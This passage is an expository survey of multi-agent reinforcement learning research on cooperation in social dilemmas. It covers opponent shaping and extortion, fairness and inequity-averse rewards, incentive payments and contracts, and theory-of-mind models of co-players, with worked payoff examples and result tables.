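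Very different neural network parameters can produce identical behaviour, so an agent that infers its co-player's policy from moves cannot tell which parameters the co-player is updating. Foerster and colleagues blame this for the fall from 80% to 60% in the Coin Game. POLA, a 2022 revision of LOLA, limits how far each update can change behaviour, however much the parameters change. Extortion seems less fragile in this respect. Press and Dyson tried ten assumptions about which parts of its strategy the co-player could change most easily, and the co-player gave in under all of them.

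### Shapers against shapers

Even if LOLA outperforms naive learning, another method may do better against LOLA. Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order learner, which expects its co-player to use LOLA. Each entry lists the row player's average reward first.

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

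A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA, whether its opponent is a naive learner, a LOLA player or a second-order LOLA player. But when a LOLA player facing another LOLA player switches to second-order LOLA, its average reward falls from −1.04 to −1.17, so players appear to have no incentive to go beyond first-order LOLA. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that this result covers only gradient-based learning rules. M-FOS, which searches more widely, learned to exploit LOLA.

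Shapers that have trained only against naive learners can also do badly against one another. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and its relative SHAPER both learned to drive straight on in Chicken, because naive learners get out of the way. DUOS did not give way to them, so they mostly crashed. M-FOS and SHAPER both scored far below the naive learner in that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners were among the worst at cooperating with their own copies, while M-FOS agents that had trained against each other cooperated almost from the first match. Later researchers used agents' attempts to extort each other to bring about cooperation.

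### Shaping and manipulation

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which introduced SHAPER, defines shaping as acting to "manipulate" a co-player's learning. One reply is that every reciprocating strategy does this. Tit-for-tat, which belongs to the same family of strategies as extortion, changes what a learner will do by changing which actions are rewarded. If influence through incentives counts as manipulation, most of what sustains cooperation is also manipulation.

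A more useful test is whether the learner gets a higher reward than it would under mutual defection, since it can guarantee itself at least that much by always defecting.

| Shaper | Learner's payoff per round | Payoff from mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed extortioner, factor 3 | 1.91 | 1 |
| LOLA | −1.54 | −2 |
| M-FOS trained on naive learners | −2.14 | −2 |
| DUOS | about 0.6 | 1 |

The figure for DUOS follows from the two cooperation rates above. LOLA gains more than its partner, but both gain. A fixed extortioner must also leave its partner a gain, because otherwise the partner would have no reason to cooperate. M-FOS and DUOS escape this limit by changing their policies as the learner adjusts. The learner keeps moving towards what would have scored well a moment earlier, and it does worse than if it had never learned to cooperate.

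Press and Dyson argued that a player can resist extortion if it has a theory of mind, the ability to represent what the other player wants and how that player might respond. Such a player can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, until the extortioner offers a better share. But refusal works only if the extortioner is still adjusting its strategy to the other player's behavior. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew they faced a program, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one, and people cooperated with both at similar rates once they had learned how the programs behaved.

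## Fairness preferences and payments between agents, from 2018

A shaper steers its co-player through its moves in the game. Designers can also change the rewards that agents learn from, either by making each agent's reward depend on how the others are doing or by letting agents pay one another. The learning rule can then stay as simple as a naive learner's.

The simplest version adds a share w of the co-player's payoff to the agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the co-player cooperates, the agent then gets 3 + 3w for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 5w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting. Once w reaches 2/3, cooperation is at least as good whatever the co-player does, so the dilemma disappears. Du and colleagues call this preference altruism in their survey, in a form that mixes the agent's reward with the group's average. But an altruist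 is easy to exploit, like any unconditional cooperator.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes instead. They took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If rᵢ is agent i's payoff and there are N agents, agent i learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

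The α term penalises the agent for being behind others and the β term for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma the row player's payoffs become:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −5α |
| **Defect** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

With β = 0.4, defecting on a cooperator yields 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 3, so it is no longer better than cooperating. But cooperating with a defector still yields at best 0, while defecting yields 1, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however guilty the players are. This turns the dilemma into a coordination problem like the stag hunt. With β = 0.5 and no envy, a player should cooperate only if its co-player cooperates more than two-thirds of the time. An envy weight of 1 raises that threshold to 12/13. Two naive learners that start out equally likely to cooperate or defect drift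 towards cooperation only if β exceeds 0.6 + α.

Players in a game with many steps earn rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared running scores, which fade over time, instead of single rewards. This lets small weights have large effects. Their best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. A guilt weight of 0.05 would change nothing in the matrix above, but if the running score fades by 2.5% a step, one apple counts for a total of 40 across later steps. An agent that is ahead of everyone then incurs a total penalty of about 0.05 × 40 = 2 for an apple worth 1.

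### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents on two games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field more slowly as waste builds up in a separate body of water, and above a certain level of waste none grow. Each episode starts just above that level. An agent can clear waste, but it has to leave the field to do so and earns nothing for the work. Harvest is a version of the common-pool game in which twelve agents learned to remove one another with a beam. In both Cleanup and Harvest, the beam instead takes 50 points from the agent it hits and 1 point from the agent that fires it.

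Guilt led agents to cooperate in Cleanup. Two of the five agents did most of the cleaning, because cleaning gives the others more apples, which is the quickest way for an agent to shrink its lead. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest, where restraint has no such immediate effect on anyone's score. Envy brought no improvement in Cleanup, but in Harvest one envious agent among five was enough to make harvesting sustainable, because it fined agents that took too much. The group lost much of its reward to these fines.

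*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) lists group scores in Cleanup of 89 for ordinary learners and 275 for inequity-averse ones. In Harvest, the scores are 485 and 750, respectively.

Hughes and colleagues attribute much of the gain to timing. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. Guilt and envy penalize the learner immediately. When the researchers delayed this penalty, the gain disappeared.

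Having every agent maximise the group's total reward does not easily replace fairness preferences. When Jaques and colleagues added a share of the others' rewards to each agent's own in the same games, the totals rose. But in Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 points left at least one agent with a reward of zero or less.

### Rewarding influence

Jaques and colleagues' own method never looks at the other agents' rewards. Agent k receives a bonus when its action changes what another agent j is likely to do:

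cₖ = Σⱼ KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s) ].

The first distribution gives the probability of each of j's actions in state s, given the action k took. The second averages these probabilities over all the actions k could have taken. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. Suppose k moves or waits with equal probability, and j heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k waits. The average is 0.5, so k receives a bonus of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 for either action. The bonus would be 0 if k's action did not affect j's.

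In one Cleanup run, the agent with this bonus learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their field of view. In a second experiment, agents received the bonus for messages sent over a separate channel. In a third, each agent trained a network to predict the others' actions and used the predictions to work out its own influence. Only the third version lets agents train without access to one another's policies.

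| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

No version beats inequity aversion in both games. The formula also doesn't favour helpful influence over harmful influence, since blocking an agent's path changes its behaviour just as opening a door for it does. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this for actions but argue that messages are safer, because a listener that learns only from its own rewards will ignore messages that do not help it. In support, the agents that messages influenced most also tended to earn most, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

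### Populations with mixed preferences

In most of these experiments all the agents had the same preferences. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, varied them, using a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It expresses a preference as an angle. If r is an agent's reward and r̄ the average reward of the others, the current split has the angle θ = arctan(r̄/r), and the agent learns from

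U = r − w |θ* − θ|,

where θ* is the angle it prefers and w a weight. At 0° an agent wants everything for itself, at 45° an equal split, and at 90° everything for the others.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode of Cleanup or a Harvest variant with separate apple patches. The equality measure is again 1 when all agents receive the same reward.

| Population | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality |
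|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −10 | 0.16 | 588 | 0.90 |
| All 45° | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| All 90° | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6 | 0.38 | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |

Populations of pure altruists produced a lot but shared it unequally. Because every agent preferred that the others get the apples, a few agents specialised in eating them while the rest did the work. The mixed populations averaging 75° mostly avoided this, which McKee and colleagues attribute to their diversity.

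The experiment only partly supports that reading, because it included no uniform population at 75°. Uniform and mixed populations can be compared only at an average of 45°, where their totals differ little. An orientation just short of full altruism might therefore explain most of the gain without diversity. The Harvest variant provides some direct evidence that diversity helps, since a wider spread of angles was associated with a higher median reward when the average angle was high. The same test found no significant effect in Cleanup.

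### Letting evolution choose the preference

Researchers specified the preference by hand in all these cases, but Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved it in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Each agent's extra reward came from a neural network with two hidden units that took every player's recent rewards as input. Agents learned their policies within a lifetime, while selection and mutation changed the reward networks over a longer period.

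When each agent had its own network and met others at random, the networks evolved to be selfish. Group scores in Cleanup stayed near 0, the same as with no network, and in Harvest they rose only moderately above the usual 400. This is what evolutionary theory predicts for a population that mixes at random. Two changes overcame it:

- **Matching like with like.** Cooperative agents played with other cooperative agents, much like Axelrod and Hamilton's clusters of tit-for-tat players. This worked only if the agents also had reward networks.
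- **Sharing the network.** All five players in an episode used the same reward network, which reproduced according to the group's total score, while each policy reproduced according to its own score.

The second scheme matched the hand-designed inequity aversion without anyone having to identify the cooperators. In Cleanup, the evolved reward function only had to reward an agent when others were rewarded, while Harvest needed a more complicated one. The designer no longer wrote the reward function but still had to decide that reward networks would compete on the group's total reward.

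### Friends and strangers at random

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used social preferences only during training. At the start of each training episode, the program randomly set how much each agent shared in the others' rewards and gave each agent only a noisy reading of these values. At test time, the agents played the original selfish game without reward sharing.

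Baker's payoffs were 4 for a lone defector, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −2 for a lone cooperator. In a single round with these payoffs, a player does best to cooperate if it puts at least a third of its weight on the co-player's reward, and to defect otherwise. Under Baker's sampling rule, a given player reaches that threshold in 3/8 of two-player episodes. An agent therefore meets both cooperators and defectors, and because it cannot be sure which it is facing, it has to judge by what the other does. Two selfish learners don't encounter this mix, because both soon defect all the time.

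In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, selfish learners ended up defecting against each other. Agents trained with Baker's method cooperated with their own copies, and defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Uncertainty about how rewards were shared mattered, since reciprocity never emerged when agents in the same group shared rewards equally and knew it. Training also had to include games against past versions of the policy.

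When three agents took turns playing in pairs while the third watched, they learned to treat a stranger according to how it had treated others. They were worse at remembering a partner over many rounds. After building up a history with one agent, they cooperated with it up to 60% more than with a known defector in some runs, but this effect was far from reliable. Baker also found that agents formed lasting teams in more complex environments.

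### Paying for cooperation

Agents can also keep their selfish aims and pay each other. Suppose player 1 promises player 2 an amount x for cooperating. If player 1 cooperates, player 2 gets 3 + x for cooperating or 5 for defecting. If player 1 defects, those payoffs are x and 1. Any x above 2 therefore makes cooperation player 2's better choice in both cases. Player 1 can gain from making the offer even if it intends to defect. With x = 2.1, it gets 5 − 2.1 = 2.9 and player 2 gets 2.1, and both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection.

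The most direct way to build this in is gifting, which adds a "give reward" action to an agent's existing actions. Ordinary learners use it poorly. A gift lowers the giver's reward immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, usually several episodes later. The giver gets no benefit within the episode, so it learns to stop giving.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, dealt with the delay by separating payments from moves. In their method, LIO, each agent has an ordinary policy and an incentive function that sets a payment for each other agent based on the other agents' actions. The agent adjusts this function according to how the payments change what the recipients learn. Suppose, for one update in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that both players cooperate half the time, pay 1 for the other's cooperation and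 0 for defection, and learn with a step size of 0.1.

1. **Play.** Each player collects its game payoff plus any payment.
2. **The recipient learns.** Without payments its slope would be −(1 + 0.5) = −1.5. The payment adds 1, so its probability of cooperating falls from 0.50 to 0.45 instead of 0.35.
3. **Play again** with the updated policies.
4. **The payer works backwards.** One more unit of payment would have raised the recipient's new probability by 0.1. The payer's own game payoff rises with that probability at the rate 4 − 0.45 = 3.55, so the extra unit would have been worth 0.355.
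5. **The payer subtracts the cost.** An extra unit falls due only when the recipient cooperates, which was half the time in the first round of play. If costs carry a weight of 0.1, that takes off 0.05.

The net slope is +0.305, so the payment for cooperation rises. Both parts of the slope for defection are negative, so that payment stays at 0. Once the payment for cooperation exceeds 1 + p, where p is the payer's probability of cooperating, the recipient starts learning to cooperate. LOLA predicts a co-player's learning step and influences it through moves in the game, whereas an LIO agent pays the recipient directly and waits until the recipient has taken the step.

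Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They also devised the Escape Room, a game in which a player earns 10 points by leaving through a door that opens only while another player pulls a lever. A player who changes position otherwise loses 1 point. Ordinary learners never earned a positive reward in this game, while LIO agents consistently found the best joint outcome. In Cleanup, LIO agents divided the cleaning and harvesting almost optimally.

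These payments are not quite transfers, however, because they count against the payer only when its incentive function is trained, not when its policy is trained. The recipient therefore gains reward without reducing the reward used to train the payer's policy. A firm that had to pay out of its own profits would face a harder problem.

### Binding contracts

Contracts make a payment binding once the agents have agreed to it. Suppose both players may sign a rule that anyone who defects pays the other 2.5. A lone defector then gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and its victim also gets 2.5. If both defect, their payments cancel out and each still gets 1. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (3 instead of 2.5) or defects (2.5 instead of 1). Selfish players sign because signing leads to 3 each and refusing leads to 1 each.

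In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell extended this to Markov games. They proved that if everyone can observe the full state and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every equilibrium in which players act rationally at each point maximizes the group's total reward. The proof assumes an enforcer that neither player can evade. Baker also notes that, in practice, it may be hard to specify which actions a contract should cover when cooperation is a long sequence of movements.

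### Has the designer assumed the answer?

Hughes and colleagues chose not to compare their agents with ones that maximise the group's total reward because, they argued, using such agents assumes away the problem of how individuals become altruistic. A critic could object to guilt for much the same reason. An agent that loses reward whenever it is ahead has been given part of the solution in advance, so its cooperation is little evidence of whether selfish learners would cooperate.

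How much this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who owns all the agents can build in the preference deliberately, but needs to know whether it produces good behaviour in games it was not tuned for. The evolved rewards suggest that it may not, since Cleanup and Harvest needed different ones. For someone who wants to know how cooperation arises among selfish agents, Baker's tests are better evidence, because his agents had no social preferences when he measured their behaviour.

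Exploitation is a more serious problem for anyone who does not control all the agents. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", since guilt worked in Cleanup only if most of the group had it. An owner would do better to enter a selfish agent and let the others clean. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* adds altruism to fairness. Its agents achieved higher group rewards and more equality than inequity-averse agents, but they are no better protected against a selfish neighbour.

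### When the rewards change

The right size for a fixed payment depends on the game's payoffs. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma doubles, a promise of 2.1 no longer outweighs the temptation, which has grown from 2 to 4. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposed payments that adjust automatically. In its method, DRIVE, an agent reports its reward to its neighbours if its last step went at least as well as it expected. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported figure, and both agents correct their rewards by that difference.

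If one player keeps defecting on a cooperator, the defector reports 5 and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies −5. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5. Swapping the two payoffs makes cooperation the better choice against either move in any prisoner's dilemma, whatever the scale of the payoffs.

Altmann and colleagues ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coins with two and four players, and a twelve-player Harvest 20 times each, with rewards that rose steadily, decayed, jumped in steps or oscillated. The first three patterns did not significantly affect DRIVE. When rewards oscillated, its performance dipped as they came close to zero, then recovered quickly. LIO maintained its performance in four-player Coins but deteriorated in the other environments.

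The comparison with inequity aversion is less informative because Altmann and colleagues gave it a guilt weight of only 0.05. With their payoffs, removing the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma requires a weight of at least 1/3, so by their own payoff formula inequity aversion could not remove it even before any rewards changed. The required weight is the gain from defecting divided by the difference between the defector's and the victim's payoffs, so it stays the same when all payoffs double.

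DRIVE also relies on honest replies. An agent that sends false ones can penalise neighbours that have done nothing wrong, and if no agent replies, they all revert to ordinary learning.

### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

Guilt, envy and social value orientation all require an agent to know the other agents' rewards. A simulator can supply them, but a company has no reason to share its vehicles' rewards with a rival. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then apply that model to the others' observations and actions. The agent thereby estimates the reward it would have received in their place and uses the estimate in an ordinary social preference.

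They tested this in the Escape Room, Cleanup and Harvest. In all three, the best version beat selfish learners both in total reward and on a measure that also counts how evenly the reward was shared. In the first two games it matched agents that saw the true rewards. Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup did better with estimates than with true rewards, and the estimates more than doubled the worst-off agent's reward. In Harvest the true rewards gave a higher total, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent. The agents needed the others' observations and actions during training. In the main experiments they also all valued the same things, the condition in which an agent's own reward best predicts another's.

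Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, combined a similar idea with protection against exploitation. Their agent predicts the co-player's response to each of its possible actions, values the result with its own Q-function, once from its own position and once with the roles reversed, and adds the two values. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting on a cooperator scores 5 + 0 and mutual cooperation 3 + 3, exactly as if the agent could see both rewards. Subtracting the second value gives a hostile policy. The agent learns both policies and switches between them according to how cooperative the co-player has been, much as amTFT does, but without a separate training phase beforehand.

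They tested it on repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the traveller's dilemma (a game of competing claims), and on a small version of Cleanup. Pairs that always used the cooperative policy learned to cooperate faster than algorithms that shared rewards, and cooperated more. A single switching agent also led a standard learner to cooperate when it would otherwise have defected, even while both were still learning. Every experiment had two players, so an agent that suffered a defection knew whom to punish.

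## Modelling the beliefs and aims of other agents, from 2018

An agent that estimates a co-player's reward or predicts its next move has a crude model of that co-player. A fuller model, or theory of mind, also covers what the co-player knows and what it is trying to achieve. In a learning agent, theory of mind is a component that takes the co-player's behaviour as input, estimates a hidden property such as its goal, and passes the estimate to the policy.

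Strict self-play gives an agent little reason to learn to model others, because its only partner is itself. Two copies that keep meeting in a corridor can both learn to keep left without working out which side the other prefers. A hidden quantity is worth estimating only if it varies between episodes. Copies always follow the same policy, but their private goals and observations can differ, so estimating those can help even in self-play. Baker repeatedly changed how much each agent shared in the others' rewards during training, and his agents learned to judge partners by their conduct.

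### Inferring aims and beliefs from behaviour

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network that only observes other agents. One part compresses recordings of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes the agent's character. A second part does the same for the current episode, to capture the agent's present state of mind. A third part uses both summaries and the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next move and the object it will collect.

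In their best-known test, the observed agent had to make a detour before fetching its preferred object, and the objects sometimes changed places during the detour. If the agent could not see the swap, it went to where the object had been. The network learned to predict this mistake, although its own input included the new positions. But the network only predicts behaviour and does not act, so the experiment cannot show whether such predictions would make an agent more cooperative.

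In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Roberta Raileanu and colleagues trained an agent to guess its co-player's goal and use the guess to choose its own actions. The agent's policy takes as input the state, its own goal and the guessed goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same policy from the co-player's position with the two goals swapped, and compares the output with the co-player's actual move. It then adjusts the guess, but not the network's weights, to make that move more probable. The method helped in both cooperative and adversarial games. It works less well if the co-player pursues the same goal by different means, because the agent assumes that others would act as it would in their place.

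Inverse planning lets the designer choose that assumption. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed it as an account of how people interpret movement in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). The observer assumes that others plan reasonably well, works out what each possible aim g would lead them to do, and applies Bayes' rule to their actions a in states s:

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) · P(a₁ | s₁, g) · … · P(aₜ | sₜ, g).

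Suppose an agent in Cleanup takes two steps towards the river, and agents step the way their aims and beliefs suggest with probability 0.9.

| Hypothesis about the agent | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Wants apples, knows they are in the orchard | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Wants to clean | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Wants apples, wrongly expects them by the river | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Someone else is probably cleaning, so the observer can now plan to go for the apples. Further steps towards the river will not separate the last two hypotheses, because both predict them. The observer has to wait for a situation in which they predict different actions, such as when the agent arrives and finds no apples.

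### What a correct prediction is worth

Even a perfect prediction changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent's best action depends on what the co-player does. In *Modeling Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Games Using Adaptive Feedback Control*, Freire, Arsiwalla and colleagues (2019) built an agent that illustrates this. It learns to use the last round to predict the co-player's next move, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. It then makes the move with the highest payoff in the current round against the predicted move. These are its replies in four of the games they used.

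| Game | If it predicts cooperation | If it predicts defection |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect |
| Harmony game | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
| Chicken | Defect | Cooperate |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the prediction makes no difference. To cooperate, the agent would also need to know how its move affects later rounds. Freire and colleagues tested two other designs that feed the prediction into a second learner, which chooses moves based on the rewards they have brought. In one design the predictor learns from its accuracy, and in the other from the co-player's reward. All three predictive agents outperformed pure reinforcement learners on average across the five games, but this average cannot show that prediction helps in a social dilemma.

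If the co-player is also a predictor, the agent has to predict its predictions. In a common scheme, a level-0 agent follows a fixed rule, and an agent at each higher level gives the best reply to the level below. In Chicken, if level 0 always cooperates, level 1 defects, level 2 cooperates and level 3 defects. Two level-3 agents crash because each expects the other to give way. Deeper reasoning helps only if the agent judges its co-player's depth correctly. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects.

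### Separate models of self and other

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, gave an agent one level of such reasoning. Active inference is a framework from neuroscience in which an agent prefers actions with low expected free energy,

G = E[ −ln P(o | C) − KL( Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s) ) ],

plus the expected free energy of later steps. The first term is small when the agent expects observations o that fit its preferences C. The second subtracts the information it expects to gain, measured by how far an observation would shift its beliefs Q about the state s.

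The agent keeps separate beliefs about its own state, the world, the co-player's state, and what the co-player believes about the world. At each planning step, it predicts the co-player's likely actions from the beliefs and preferences it attributes to the co-player. It updates its beliefs about the world to account for those actions, then evaluates its own options against each of them.

In one test, two agents in opposite corners of a three-by-three grid had to swap places. Without the model, both headed through the centre, collided and got stuck. When one agent had the model, it predicted that the other would take the centre and went round. In another test, both agents knew of one apple and were equally far from it. Without the model, both went for it and only one got it. With the model, one agent searched elsewhere and found a second apple.

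These comparisons are demonstrations on two small tasks, without statistics over repeated runs. In the swapping task, the ordinary agent modelled the other agent as moving at random, so any forecast of purposeful movement would have been an improvement. In the apple task, both agents started with the same knowledge, so neither test required the agent to recognise a false belief. The agent also received the other's goals in advance. Giving both agents the model might create a new problem, because each could leave the known apple to the other.

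Planning also takes much more computation as agents are added. With nine actions and three steps, as in the swapping task, one agent has 729 action sequences to consider. Two agents have 531,441 combinations between them, and three have about 387 million. Pitliya and colleagues prune unlikely branches, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Learned tokens that stand for a partner's thoughts

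A network can avoid the search by learning to output its guess directly. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) did this in *TOM2VEC* with Qwen3-8B, a small open language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. They argue that a written guess commits the agent to one account of its partner, while a list of numbers can represent several possibilities at once.

1. During training, a copy of the model plays the partner and writes its reasoning.
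2. The program takes the model's internal state at ten points in that text, which gives ten vectors.
3. The main agent, which sees only its own side of the game, learns to produce ten vectors that point in the same directions. It receives no reward for playing well.
4. In later games, the agent produces its ten vectors first, then reasons and acts with them as part of its input.

They tested the method in Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and a score, and in Decrypto. In Decrypto, a player sends clues to a teammate (the decoder), who must use them to work out a code before an eavesdropper (the interceptor) does.

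| Agent | Overcooked score | Wins as decoder | Wins as interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 | 10.4% | 87.4% |
| Prompted to consider its partner | 96.4 | 12.8% | 88.2% |
| Majority choice of three attempts | 98.7 | 12.0% | 90.5% |
| Trained to write out its partner's reasoning | 97.6 | 13.6% | 93.0% |
| Trained with vectors | 106.7 | 14.8% | 93.5% |

An Overcooked agent given its partner's actual next action and intention scored 117.7, so the vectors closed about half the gap between the untrained agent and this upper bound. The agent that took the majority of three attempts gained much less, which suggests that extra thinking alone does not explain the result. The comparison with the fourth row supports using vectors instead of text in Overcooked, but in Decrypto the differences between those two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

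It is harder to show that the vectors represent another mind. Both cooks are the same model in the same kitchen, so learning to predict the partner's reasoning may only teach the agent more about the task. The gain of 17.3 points with GPT-5.4, a partner absent from training, shows that the skill transfers, but an agent that had only learned to cook better would also do better with a new partner.

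Sivakumaran and colleagues address this by corrupting the context they derive the vectors from. Vectors from the partner's real context made its true reasoning easier to predict than vectors from an altered kitchen or from a partner with hostile intentions. The vectors therefore carry information about the partner's situation and intent, though this test does not show that this information is why the agent plays better.

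### Mice and artificial agents

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in both brains and artificial neural networks that one player tracks another. Two mice separated by a transparent divider received water only if they poked their noses into their ports within a short time of each other, eventually 0.75 seconds. After training, 76% of pairs did this more often than expected by chance. Mice coordinated less when an opaque divider blocked their view, or when the researchers suppressed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in social decisions.

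The artificial agents, each with its own recurrent network, did a similar task on a grid and were rewarded for reaching their ports within two steps of each other. The ports moved after each success, so a fixed routine would not work. Like the mice, the agents learned to wait for a partner that was further away. Agents trained without information about their partner learned to get water alone but never learned to coordinate.

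The researchers then removed groups of units from the trained networks. Some units were most active when the agent was close to its port and its partner was far away. Without them, the agents poked too early and missed more often. Others were most active when both agents were close, and removing these cut the number of pokes by 73%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

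These removals are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the agents used the units to coordinate. The resemblance to mice is partly to be expected, since any learner that succeeds at this task has to track how far away its partner is. The agents could read that distance from their input, so they did not have to infer a belief or an aim. The players also gained from the same outcome, so the study tests coordination without the temptation to defect.

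### An agent that predicts itself

All of these designs keep the agent's decision separate from the world that it predicts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory without this separation. Their agent holds beliefs about complete "universes", each of which specifies how everyone behaves, including the agent itself. If w(λ | h) is the probability of universe λ after history h, the agent predicts the observation e that will follow its action a as

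ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a), where w(λ | h, a) ∝ w(λ | h) λ(a | h).

An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about the environment only on what it observes. This agent also updates on its own action, giving more weight to universes in which it was likely to act that way. If some of those universes contain a copy of the agent, its action is evidence about what the copy will do.

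Take the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Let α be the agent's probability that its co-player is an exact copy, and suppose an unrelated co-player would cooperate with probability c. The agent then expects

- 3[α + (1 − α)c] if it cooperates;
- 1 + 4(1 − α)c if it defects.

The agent does better by cooperating when α, the probability that its opponent is a copy of itself, exceeds (1 + c)/(3 + c), where c is the probability that an unrelated player cooperates. This threshold is 1/3 if unrelated players always defect and 1/2 if they always cooperate. Even an entirely selfish agent cooperates when it is certain that it faces a copy, because it receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

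The agents can also discover their similarity. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which two identical agents care only about the current round. Both defect at first, but each round of matching moves raises the probability they assign to being copies, and with these payoffs they cooperate once it passes 1/2. Suppose this probability starts at 0.1, and a randomly drawn policy has a 1/8 chance of defecting in all of the first three rounds and a 1/16 chance of defecting in all of the first four. The probability of a copy is then 0.47 after three rounds and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/16) = 0.64 after four, so both cooperate from the fifth round on. If the starting probability is too low, they defect forever. A preference for simple hypotheses favours a high starting probability, because describing one policy used twice takes less information than describing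 two policies.

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because they judge an action by what it causes. They argue that the players move at the same time, so one player's choice cannot influence the other's even if the two are correlated, and defection still yields a higher payoff whatever the copy does.

Meulemans and colleagues accept that the link is "informational" and not causal, but argue that the agent's deliberation is part of the universe. Treating its choice as an intervention from outside therefore ignores evidence and leads two copies to earn 1 each instead of 3. Their agents follow evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent should expect to happen once it learns that it has taken that action.

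The dispute over theory hardly matters to a designer who installs the same program in both players, because a program that cooperates with its copy earns more than one that defects against its copy. The choice of theory matters more when the players' similarity is partial or uncertain. A player that cooperates because it wrongly believes its opponent is similar earns 0 if the opponent defects.

The convergence proofs need strong assumptions. The agent's hypotheses must include the true universe, with the agent itself in it, and must give every possible action some probability. In the general construction, all agents consult the same idealised oracle, which no computer could run. Meulemans and colleagues expect that in practical approximations the agent's hypotheses will not include the true universe.

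Two agents may also cooperate because each believes the other will defect if it does so itself, a belief that goes untested as long as neither defects. The same paper proves that, in the general setting, any deterministic policy can be the agent's best response under suitable prior beliefs. The framework therefore allows one-shot cooperation without predicting it.

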